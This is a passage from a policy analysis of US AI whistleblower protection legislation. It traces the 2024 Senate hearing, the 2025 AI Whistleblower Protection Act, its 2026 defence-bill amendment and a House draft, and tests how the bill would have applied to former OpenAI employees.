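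He explained the two requests in his written testimony. He wrote that an employee cannot easily tell which part of the government has expertise in a given problem, and wants to reach someone who understands it and has some power to act. He also argued that the law should protect reports of a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society", as well as reports of suspected violations of law.

Such a law would cover a researcher who warns an agency that a lawful product helps people make a biological weapon. Read literally, it would also cover almost any complaint about AI, because nearly every new technology imposes some risk on society. The Whistleblower Protection Act avoids this by requiring that a danger be substantial and specific. Saunders was answering a question aloud, not drafting a statute, and nobody at the hearing asked him which risks the law should cover.

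Mitchell testified that while studying ethics in the industry, she had to work out alone when a worker may blow the whistle and when doing so would break an NDA. She wanted an agency that workers could call with hypothetical questions. She also suggested requiring companies to explain whistleblowing to new staff, with clear support from company leaders. Currently, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company with lawyers ready to exploit the smallest mistake, and someone who lost their job might have no money for a lawyer.

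*Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) compared technology with finance, where whistleblowers can go to the SEC, and asked for similar support for technology workers. But Mitchell wrote that existing protections are "virtually meaningless, as far as I can understand", because most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so a company can easily retaliate and claim it was doing something else.

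Mitchell's criticism goes too far for stronger laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley, under which an employer cannot win merely by pointing to another reason for the dismissal. It fits the Occupational Safety and Health Act better, because that law requires workers to prove more. The criticism is therefore a better reason to look closely at the burden of proof in any new law than to doubt that a new law could help.

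Toner described the legal gap most precisely. She said that because so few rules applied to technology companies, many worrying practices were not illegal, and it was very unclear whether existing whistleblower laws covered people who reported them. An employee would have to guess: "is this enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me?" Kohn's advice to complain anonymously to the SEC did not remove that doubt for people whose concerns had nothing to do with investors.

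Blumenthal called her point really important and restated it. He said a company's failure to develop safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal, and a strict reading of whistleblower law might then leave the employee who reported it unprotected. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, had accepted the central argument of the June letter.

Toner had also said that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". That lack is a reason to protect whistleblowers quickly, but it may also limit what their warnings achieve. If a company has broken no law, the agency that receives a warning may have no power to act on it, and Saunders's second condition for a good contact point would not be met. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who led the Senate's whistleblower caucus with Grassley, made a related point that November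 in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024), saying that clear rules help regulators use what whistleblowers give them. Still, a warning about a lawful danger could prompt Congress to write the missing rule and other agencies to prepare.

Blumenthal then asked whether companies rewarded their staff for safety. Harris recalled a friend of a friend who never joined teams like Harris's at Facebook, because success meant that nothing happened and there was nothing to put in a performance review. He had also heard of people who had to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. Mitchell said nobody gets promoted for "the bad headlines that never exist", so people who work on safety tend to stay in junior jobs and have little influence over how the company behaves. If that is typical, the employees who know most about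 a danger often have little power to fix it from inside the company.

None of the three answers about whistleblowing addressed trade secrets or the concern Joshua Achiam had raised in June that a disclosure could itself be dangerous. Elsewhere in her testimony, Mitchell proposed that companies show sensitive material to approved outsiders under an NDA. A government contact point like the one Saunders wanted would similarly let people report information without making it public.

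### The senators who later sponsored the bill

Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) lists six senators besides Blumenthal who asked questions: Hawley, Klobuchar, Blackburn, Padilla, Kennedy and Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee. Eight months later, three of them and three other senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

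| Original sponsor, according to *S. 1792* (U.S. Congress, 2025) | Part in the 2024 hearing |
|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley | Did not speak |
| Chris Coons | Did not speak |
| Marsha Blackburn | Asked about privacy and AI agents |
| Amy Klobuchar | Asked about journalism and election deepfakes |
| Josh Hawley | Asked about OpenAI's safety practices and China |
| Brian Schatz | Did not speak |

The hearing may have helped to persuade Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, but none of them asked about whistleblowers there, and all three were promoting other AI proposals at the time. Blumenthal was the only senator who asked about the subject. The transcript does not show who was in the room when he did, and senators were coming and going for votes and other hearings. Blumenthal himself was not a sponsor of the bill. As of May 2026, the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 listed only one sponsor beyond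 the original six, Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan.

Coons took no part in the hearing, but he sat on the full Judiciary Committee and had once chaired the subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), the printed record of an earlier hearing, shows his committee membership, and the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws* (2025) mentions his time as chair. Schatz had led the five senators who wrote to Altman in July. Grassley had been pursuing the company since at least that month, so he already knew about its agreements before the hearing.

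Experts had already told the subcommittee that AI workers might want protection, at a hearing on Blumenthal and Hawley's framework on 12 September 2023. *Experts Highlight Need for Whistleblower Protections in Senate Hearing on AI Regulation* (Reeves, 2023) reported this eight months before Piper's first article on OpenAI's exit papers. The 2024 witnesses could add a recent, well-documented case, which Saunders could describe at first hand.

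People who already cared about whistleblowing considered the hearing significant. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, puts whistleblower protection first among three recommendations that the witnesses repeatedly made. The writer had worked on whistleblower protection, which may have affected the emphasis, but Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for it in their opening statements, before any senator had mentioned it.

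In the same month, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced an AI civil rights bill that included protection for whistleblowers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that would have protected employees who spoke out, arguing that the bill as a whole was too stringent.

By early November, Grassley was calling for Congress and the private sector to work "in lock step" on stronger whistleblower protections. He told Bloomberg Tax that accountability was crucial in evolving industries such as AI, and that he saw a growing appetite to fix the law's shortfalls.

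## May 2025: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and what it took from 2024

Little is public about how Grassley's calls for stronger protection in November 2024 became a bill six months later. Republicans won control of the Senate that November, and in January 2025 he became chair of the powerful Judiciary Committee. As chair, he set the committee's agenda and had a larger staff than when he wrote to Altman as a minority member of another committee.

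The new post did not give him control over the bill. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana, because it deals with how employers treat workers. The Judiciary subcommittee that had heard testimony from Saunders and Toner would not consider it.

### The complainants' lawyer and the campaign

Advocates including the National Whistleblower Center had spent about a year urging Congress to protect AI workers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who had filed the SEC complaint against OpenAI, chairs the Center's board.

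On 9 May 2025, six days before the bill appeared, Kohn's firm called for legislation in The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025). Luskin, then a clerk at the firm, wrote the article and used the open letter and the SEC complaint to argue that Congress had to act. Amintorabi, a legal intern at the firm, summarised it the same day in *Calls Grow for Law Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) and directed readers to the Center's form for writing to Congress.

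The bill had most of the seven things Luskin said the law should contain. It did not provide for anonymous reporting inside companies, and it had no clause preserving workers' rights under state law and other federal laws. Omitting that clause probably does little harm, because courts are reluctant to assume that Congress means to displace state law.

The article came out when the bill was probably almost finished, too late to shape it. The firm may have influenced the drafting earlier, or may only have known that a bill was coming. Luskin recommended copying recent whistleblower statutes, especially one that protects people who report tax fraud. Anyone drafting from such statutes would have produced much the same list.

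Kohn and his colleagues later named the events of 2024 as the cause of the bill. On the day Grassley introduced it, Kohn praised "the brave whistleblowers who published the Right to Warn letter" in the National Whistleblower Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Under the heading "What Sparked the Bill?", Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* names the same letter, OpenAI's agreements and the SEC complaint. These statements count as one source because they come from the same people, who had a stake in the bill, having represented the complainants and run the campaign. They were also well placed to know what prompted it, since the complainants had given Grassley's office their letter to the SEC.

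### The sponsors and their reasons

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, together with the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. On the same day, the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the companion bill, H.R. 3460, with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. The two had led a bipartisan House task force on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has the same operative wording as the Senate bill and went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. BillTrack50 lists six later cosponsors: the Democrats Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Josh Harder, Mike Levin and Eugene Vindman, and the Republican John Moolenaar.

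Obernolte was an unlikely supporter of new rules for AI companies. Bullock and Arnold call him the driving force behind a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which the House passed a week later as part of a budget bill. The whistleblower bill would only bar companies from punishing people who make certain reports. It would not require them to test a model, obtain a licence or delay a release, which helps explain why he supported it.

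The clearest evidence of OpenAI's influence is the press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It says the bill is needed because AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs "create a chilling effect on current and former employees" who want to make disclosures to the federal government. A background note at the end mentions no other company and says Grassley had written to Altman the year before about "the alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs".

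Grassley gave a further reason in an interview that his office publicised in June. He said AI whistleblowers had come to him because they thought things "aren't right" and wanted to expose them. He did not say who they were or how many. The OpenAI complainants fit the description, but so does Sarah Wynn-Williams, whose claims about Meta he had taken up in April.

In the same interview he called NDAs "a way of covering up things that are wrong", but added that his legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements". The remarks are consistent if he objected only to using NDAs to block reports of wrongdoing, and the bill restricts only that use of NDAs. His office also became more cautious about the accusation. In May it stated as fact that AI companies had restrictive agreements, and in early June it said that "some" companies did. Later that month, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower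 Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, referred only to their "alleged use".

The other sponsors put less emphasis on the agreements. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a release from Senator Chris Coons' office, repeats Grassley's sentence about the chilling effect but does not name OpenAI. In his statement, Coons said he had "long been concerned" that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do. His office presented the bill as part of his work on that problem, along with his earlier bill on access to social media companies' data. Schatz had asked Altman about nondisparagement agreements in July 2024, but in his statement on the bill he mentioned only dangers, security failures and breaches of the law. Obernolte called it "a matter of national security".

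Neither release quotes Blackburn, Klobuchar or Hawley, the three sponsors who had asked questions at the September hearing.

### What a worker could report

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a worker could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation includes any breach of federal law or regulation related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, this definition is so broad that an OpenAI employee who told Congress that the company's exit agreements broke the SEC's Rule 21F-17 could have argued that she was reporting an AI violation.

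An AI violation also includes a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The company need not have broken any law, so the bill would protect a researcher who told a federal agency that her company had lawfully released a model that helps people make biological weapons.

The bill's wording is slightly narrower than that of the Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal employees' law it resembles. That law protects disclosing evidence of a danger, while the bill requires a failure to respond to the danger. Suppose the researcher reports a dangerous test result to her manager within an hour. The company has not yet failed to respond, so it could argue under a strict reading that she has not reported an AI violation. A judge might well reject that argument, because punishing her for the report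 would itself suggest that the company was not responding appropriately. Still, the bill would protect a later report more clearly, even though it is meant to encourage early warnings.

The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as any lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The technology must be roughly as advanced as the best systems of the time. An engineer who reported that hundreds of colleagues could copy a leading model's weights would not have to show that a theft would endanger anyone.

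Both kinds of report require only that the worker reasonably believe the problem exists. She may take it to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with it. The bill would therefore protect a worker who told her manager first, unlike Dodd-Frank, which the Supreme Court has read to protect only workers who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

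The bill covers any employer in commerce that pays the worker, not only AI developers, so it could protect a nurse who reported that a hospital was ignoring dangerous errors by its diagnostic system. One part of the definition of AI excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. An employer might try to use this exclusion against someone who reported a problem with an office program that now contains a powerful chatbot. But the definition also includes machine learning techniques in general, which should make the exclusion less important.

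### The bill and the events of 2024

Several parts of the bill closely match the 2024 complaints, but that alone does not prove that the complaints led to them, because most of the wording already existed in other laws.

| Event or complaint in 2024 | Matching part of the bill | Older model | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC complaint about its NDAs | Waiver ban | Sarbanes-Oxley | Strong: Grassley gave NDAs as his reason and cited his letter to Altman |
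| The open letter's signers and Toner said that dangerous conduct might be legal | "Substantial and specific danger" | Whistleblower Protection Act | Indirect: campaigners cited the letter, but the sponsors did not |
| Aschenbrenner and Saunders described weak protection against theft | "AI security vulnerability" | No direct equivalent in these laws | Resemblance only |
| OpenAI demanded silence from people who were leaving | Covers former workers and acts after employment ends | Anti-Money Laundering Act | Moderate: Grassley mentioned former employees, but the key term is older |
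| OpenAI allegedly required consent before reports to federal authorities | Protects reports to agencies and Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley and others | Moderate: Grassley asked Altman about such requests |

The waiver ban has the best-documented connection to the 2024 controversy. Under the ban, no contract, policy or condition of employment may waive or alter the rights in the bill, including by requiring arbitration first. OpenAI's exit papers had contained a ban on criticism, a confidentiality clause and an arbitration clause. Had the bill been law, a former employee could have ignored all three when making a protected report. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises in 2024 had not changed the law that let it offer such terms, so any other company could still offer them.

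Some evidence also suggests that the problem extended beyond exit agreements. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes answers from an anonymous survey of AI workers. One respondent knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. The answers appeared before the full survey results, so they do not show how common this belief was. A waiver ban should correct it, provided that workers hear about the ban.

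Toner and the open letter's signers gave a reason to protect warnings about dangers that break no law, but the bill's wording did not come from them. Grassley had known the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for years, because a rule he had helped make permanent required federal agencies to include it in their NDAs. Anyone in his office trying to protect such warnings would naturally have used it. The bill's addition of national security fits an AI law, but no published statement traces it to a particular witness.

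Saunders's testimony may have contributed to the bill's security provision, but the public evidence does not establish that it did. He had testified under oath that engineers could have stolen GPT-4, and the bill covers just that sort of lapse. However, neither Grassley's release nor Coons's mentions Saunders or the hearing. By 2025 many members of Congress worried about foreign theft of American AI, and they did not need an OpenAI employee to suggest it. LawAI also notes that some older transport laws set up procedures for reporting "security problems, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities".

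### Wording from older whistleblower laws

Grassley's office said the bill "merges existing AI and whistleblower protection laws". Its main prohibition is nearly word for word the one in OMB.report's copy of the *Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA)*, which protects people who report money laundering. Both forbid an employer to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower, and apply to the terms of "employment or post-employment".

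That last phrase would especially help people leaving OpenAI, because the company could cancel their units after their jobs ended. The phrase predates the scandal and was already in the money laundering law. The bill's drafters did add an express statement that former employees and former contractors count as covered individuals. OpenAI's treatment of departing employees is a plausible reason for the addition, though a careful drafter might have made it anyway.

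A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue the employer in federal court, with a jury, if the department did not make a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation including her legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy.

The bill's 180-day rule and right to a jury match the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which OSHA reproduces in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. Its double back pay and time limits for going to court match Dodd-Frank, whose text Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2020) reproduce. The bill refers to the aviation whistleblower law for the Labor Department's procedure.

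Because the bill combines these laws, judges and employment lawyers already know what its words mean, and a company would have trouble arguing that it was a radical experiment. Wilson and colleagues also give a good reason for letting workers move their complaints from the Labor Department to court. OSHA, which handles these complaints for the department, took nearly four years to investigate one from the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett.

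But the borrowed parts do not fit together perfectly. A worker may sue within three years of learning of the retaliation, but no more than six years after it happened. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto describes this as at least three years to file a claim. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure gives her only 90 days to do that. Unless Congress or a court fixed this, a worker who waited a year to complain could lose her right to sue. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids the problem by setting its own 180-day limit for the complaint.

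The bill's rules of proof have a similar gap. Under the aviation law, a worker need only show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The bill expressly applies these rules to complaints at the Labor Department, but unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it doesn't say that they also apply in court. A judge would probably apply them there anyway, though an employer's lawyer would have good reason to argue otherwise.

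### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not protect reports to journalists, outside safety organisations or the general public. It takes its danger standard from the federal employees' law but leaves out that law's protection for speaking to newspapers. It therefore omits the June 2024 letter's requests that companies let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets are protected, and that they not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

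Bullock and Arnold consider the limit sensible because it stops disgruntled employees from passing technical secrets to competitors. It also avoids a problem that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam had raised, that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. These are good reasons to exclude confidential information, but they do not explain why a company should be allowed to forbid criticism based on facts that are already public.

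The bill would leave ordinary nondisparagement clauses in place. It would make a restrictive NDA unenforceable only when a company uses it against a protected report, which is narrower than AIWI's description of the bill as making restrictive NDAs unenforceable. A company could still ask every departing employee for a lifelong promise not to criticise it, the term that angered the public in May 2024. If someone who had signed wrote a critical newspaper article, the bill would not stop the company from enforcing the promise, though existing contract and labour law arguments would remain available.

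The bill also does not penalise a company merely for asking workers to sign away their whistleblower rights. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 does, as the Monolith case showed. Sayidali and colleagues consider this one of the bill's main weaknesses. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, finding that sweeping NDAs deter reports even when a court would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The bill does not require companies to tell staff about their rights either, although Wilson and colleagues wanted it to. A company could therefore give an employee the same papers as in 2024, with a week to sign, without explaining which parts were unenforceable.

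The bill does not require an anonymous channel inside companies or in government, although the letter's signers and Luskin had wanted one inside companies. It also does not create the single government contact point that Saunders had requested. It names broad groups of possible recipients and leaves the worker to choose among them. The National Whistleblower Center's *Call for the Passage of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* claims that the bill has clear guidelines for reporting security vulnerabilities to the Labor Department. This is misleading, because under the bill the department would hear complaints about retaliation, not assess whether a model's weights were safe.

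A company's breach of its own safety procedures counts as an AI violation only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed. Luskin thought the definition should also cover breaches that do neither, and gave the hurried testing of GPT-4o as an example. A tester whose company cuts her work from a month to a week may suspect that the model is dangerous but not have time to find a specific danger, so the less testing the company allows, the harder it is for her to qualify for protection. Wilson and colleagues would have solved part of this problem by also protecting reports that a company had broken its public commitments.

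The bill also gives no clear protection to people the company does not pay. Its definition of an employer depends on paying the worker, so an academic who tests a model for free would probably not be covered. Helen Toner would have had trouble claiming protection too, because a company director is normally neither an employee nor a contractor. Wilson and colleagues wanted to cover unpaid advisers and board members. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no financial reward for a successful report.

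### Kokotajlo's case under the bill

In April 2024, about a year before the bill was introduced, Kokotajlo had to choose between signing OpenAI's exit papers and risking vested units worth about $1.7 million.

If he had refused to sign and reported nothing, the bill would not have protected his units. It forbids retaliation "because of any lawful act" of reporting, and declining to sign a contract is not a report. OpenAI made the same demand of departing employees who had never complained. He would still have had to argue that the demand was invalid under contract law.

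His position would have been stronger if he had warned a senator before the 60-day deadline. If OpenAI had then cancelled his units, he could have claimed retaliation, and the company would have replied that he lost them for not signing. Under the aviation law's rules of proof, he would have had to show only that his warning contributed to the decision. OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have cancelled the units anyway, which would have been difficult because it publicly insisted that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. A jury might have concluded that he was the first to lose his units because he had just gone to Congress.

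It is less certain that Kokotajlo would have got the money. Sayidali and colleagues say a court might treat cancelled equity as retaliation, or might find its value in a private company too speculative. They suggest adding one sentence to the bill to settle the matter. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the units had no measurable value, since investors had bought some from its staff two months before he resigned. But the bill's best-known remedy, double back pay, would have given him little or nothing because he had left voluntarily. Under that remedy, a researcher on $300,000 a year who was fired and spent a year out of work could recover $600,000. Kokotajlo would instead have had to seek his units, or their value, as compensation or as some other appropriate remedy. Exclusion from future sales of units would have raised the same difficulty.

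The bill would have helped him most if he had signed the exit agreement. He could have kept his units and still confidentially warned Congress or others in the government, because OpenAI could not have used the agreement's ban on criticism or its confidentiality clause to punish a protected report. OpenAI also could not have used the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined, which still applied after his refusal in 2024. He would have needed a lawyer to tell him that he had these protections.

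All of this depends on what he wanted to report. His main fear was that OpenAI would behave irresponsibly as it approached AGI. Bullock and Arnold think that warnings about highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify, and his might not have qualified without more detail. His most concrete allegation was that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Breaking that agreed procedure would not in itself have been an AI violation, and he would have struggled to show that a search engine's strange behavior was a substantial danger to the public. If he had also known of a security flaw like the ones Saunders described, he could have reported it much more confidently.

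Disclosing trade secrets would have been another risk. The bill protects only lawful acts, and the 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets to the government applies to suspected violations of law. The bill calls a company's failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal. OpenAI could therefore have argued that revealing a trade secret to explain a lawful danger was not a lawful act. A judge might have been reluctant to accept this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Wilson and colleagues recommended extending the immunity to cover serious risks, which would have removed the doubt. Without that change, Kokotajlo would have been wise to describe the danger without explaining how the technology worked.

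The bill would not have protected a warning to a newspaper. If he had signed the exit papers and then criticised OpenAI in an interview, the company could have tried to enforce the ban and cancel his units, even if he had repeated only public facts. He was free to give his opinion to the press only because he refused to sign. The bill also would not have covered his account of the Bing test to the *New York Times*. If any of that account was confidential, OpenAI could have sued him under the agreement he signed when he joined.

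Kokotajlo supported the bill. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, he said at a whistleblower event in 2025 that knowing whether they were "legally in the clear" had mattered a great deal to him and his wife. He wanted employees to be able to keep their jobs and talk quietly to regulators, which is less drastic than resigning and going public. The bill would provide much of that for workers with a specific danger to report.

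A worker could also reach the public indirectly. If Kokotajlo had told a senator about the Bing test and his account qualified as a protected report, he would still have been protected if the senator made it public. The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC had reached the press this way, through Grassley's office.

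## June 2025 to December 2026: the proposal in committee, in the defence bill and in a House draft

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act won public support within weeks of its introduction, but the Senate committee responsible for it took no recorded action over the following year. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips dates the main letter of support to 10 June 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says 22 groups sent the letter to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

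The letter's signers included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, AI policy groups such as Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, and labour and consumer groups such as the National Employment Law Project and the National Consumers League. No AI developer signed. The groups wrote that employees and other insiders had been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". They were making the same argument that the signers of the June 2024 open letter had made to their employers, this time to the one person who could schedule a vote in committee.

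He apparently did not schedule one. In May 2026, Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, listed only two actions on the bill: its introduction and its referral to the committee, both on 15 May 2025. Another tracking site listed the same two actions for the Senate bill on 18 July 2026. After fourteen months the bill was still in committee, with no recorded hearing, amendment or vote. A chair does not have to explain why a bill has not moved, and most bills never leave committee, so the delay alone is weak evidence that anyone on the committee opposed it.

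### Amendment 6115 to the defence bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises spending. Because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, members often try to attach proposals that would not get a vote on their own. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4784, came out of the Armed Services Committee on 15 June.

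Nine days later Grassley submitted amendment 6115, with Coons as cosponsor. The Congressional Record (2026) entry gives only their names, not the subject. It fits the amendment described by Sayidali and colleagues, who said its protections were nearly identical to those in the 2025 bill and thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

The entry ends with the words "ordered to lie on the table", which mean that the amendment is on file and a senator may ask the chamber to consider it, not that it was rejected. Senators filed more than 370 amendments to the same bill that day, and the Senate votes separately on very few of them. Most of those that succeed are adopted in a package that the leaders of the Armed Services Committee assemble from proposals nobody strongly opposes. The leaders usually consult the committee responsible for each subject, so Cassidy's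 committee could still have had a say.

An amendment that gets through the Senate must also survive negotiations with the House, because the negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber has approved. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The Senate moved more slowly. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed a bill. On 12 November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported a dispute over a section on weapons technology. Five days later, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt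 (2026) urged Congress to leave out measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Any demand for a "clean" defence bill makes it harder to attach a labour law such as the whistleblower amendment, though Tiahrt was not targeting that amendment.

As of early December 2026, there was no confirmation that the whistleblower text had survived.

### Did the amendment add contractors?

The U.S. Senate text of May 2025 already covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and provides for reinstatement and double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the defence bill version "strengthens" the proposal by protecting contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies, but neither would be new.

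Three of the same writers had described the bill correctly a month earlier in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI that lists independent contractors among the people the 2025 bill protects. The August remark directly follows a comparison with California's law, which covers only employees, so they may have meant that the amendment goes further than California's law. Or the amendment may cover another group, such as people who work for a contractor's own subcontractors. Since they call the amendment and the bill nearly identical, a slip in the wording seems more likely than a major change in the law.

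### Section 113 of the House draft

A third version appeared in the House in the same month, in a much larger proposal from Jay Obernolte, who had introduced the House companion to Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, who had written to Altman with Elizabeth Warren in August 2024. Their proposal, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. It was still a draft in August.

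Section 113 has the same heading as the main section of the 2025 bill, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Obernolte was behind both House texts, so he probably based the draft on the earlier one. Sayidali and colleagues describe the draft and the other two proposals as a substantial step forward, but only "to an extent".

The clearest difference is that the draft would combine whistleblower protection with safety rules for AI companies, which the 2025 bill does not impose. It would require transparency from the developers of the most advanced models (section 111) and provide for audits by independent organisations (section 112). Helen Toner had asked the Senate for whistleblower protection, transparency and audits in September 2024.

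Combining whistleblower protection with reporting requirements could make the protection more useful. Suppose an engineer knows that her company left a failed safety test out of a report that federal law required. The 2025 bill alone would not require such a report, so she would have to argue that the failed test revealed a substantial and specific danger. With that requirement, she could point to a plain violation, and the agency that received her warning would have a rule to enforce.

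Supporters of whistleblower protection would also have to make a larger concession under the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's central bargain, under which federal law would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Depending on which state laws the override covered, it could suspend protections that workers in California already have. A member of Congress who wanted section 113 but opposed the override could not vote for section 113 alone, whereas Grassley's bill offers whistleblower protections without the override.

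By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a requirement that AI companies show they take reasonable precautions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered a catastrophic-risk framework from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. It is unconfirmed whether either plan would protect whistleblowers. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but doubted that they would act quickly.

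### What supporters wanted to change

The most thorough criticism of the bill comes from Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass it. In August 2026 they named three gaps in the bill and found all three in the defence bill and House versions too.

They first objected that the bills would help only people who had already spoken up, because a company could still ask every employee to sign an NDA that appears to forbid protected reports. They wanted Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC brought a record number of cases in the 2024 fiscal year.

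Rule 21F-17 was in force the whole time OpenAI used its exit agreements, yet the agreements broke it, according to the July 2024 complaint. A similar rule for AI would need an agency that looked for violations and fines large enough to deter companies. Gitau and colleagues therefore proposed letting the Labor Department fine a company that retaliates up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, almost three times the $18 million that J.P. Morgan paid the SEC. They also wanted criminal penalties for managers who deliberately retaliate.

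Their next concern was people whom the AI company does not pay. AI companies rely on outside researchers to test their models, and some of these researchers work for evaluation organisations that partner with the company without a paid contract. Such a researcher may be the first to see that the company published only the favourable results. Under the bill, her own organisation could not fire her for telling a regulator. But because the AI company does not employ her, it could still cut off her access to its models, which she needs to do her job.

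Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. As Sayidali and colleagues accept, a company needs to be able to withdraw access from a tester who breaks the terms, so judges would have to decide whether it did so for that reason or to punish the tester for reporting a concern. They already make similar decisions when an employer claims to have fired a whistleblower for poor work.

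Grassley has dealt with this kind of gap before. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and in 2010 they complained that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Congress amended the law that year to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. That experience would give Grassley good reason to define the protected group broadly from the start.

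The third gap is uncertainty over cancelled equity, which Sayidali and colleagues would settle by adding one sentence. Gitau and colleagues add that courts disagree about unvested equity, a disagreement that matters most to senior staff.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The July analysis is more critical of a requirement that the August article does not discuss, that someone failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains such a requirement, and they would delete it.

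They fear that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could argue that almost any response, such as a meeting or a short memo, had dealt with the problem and that the worker therefore had no protection. It would be unclear what counts as an appropriate response until courts had decided enough cases, which could take years.

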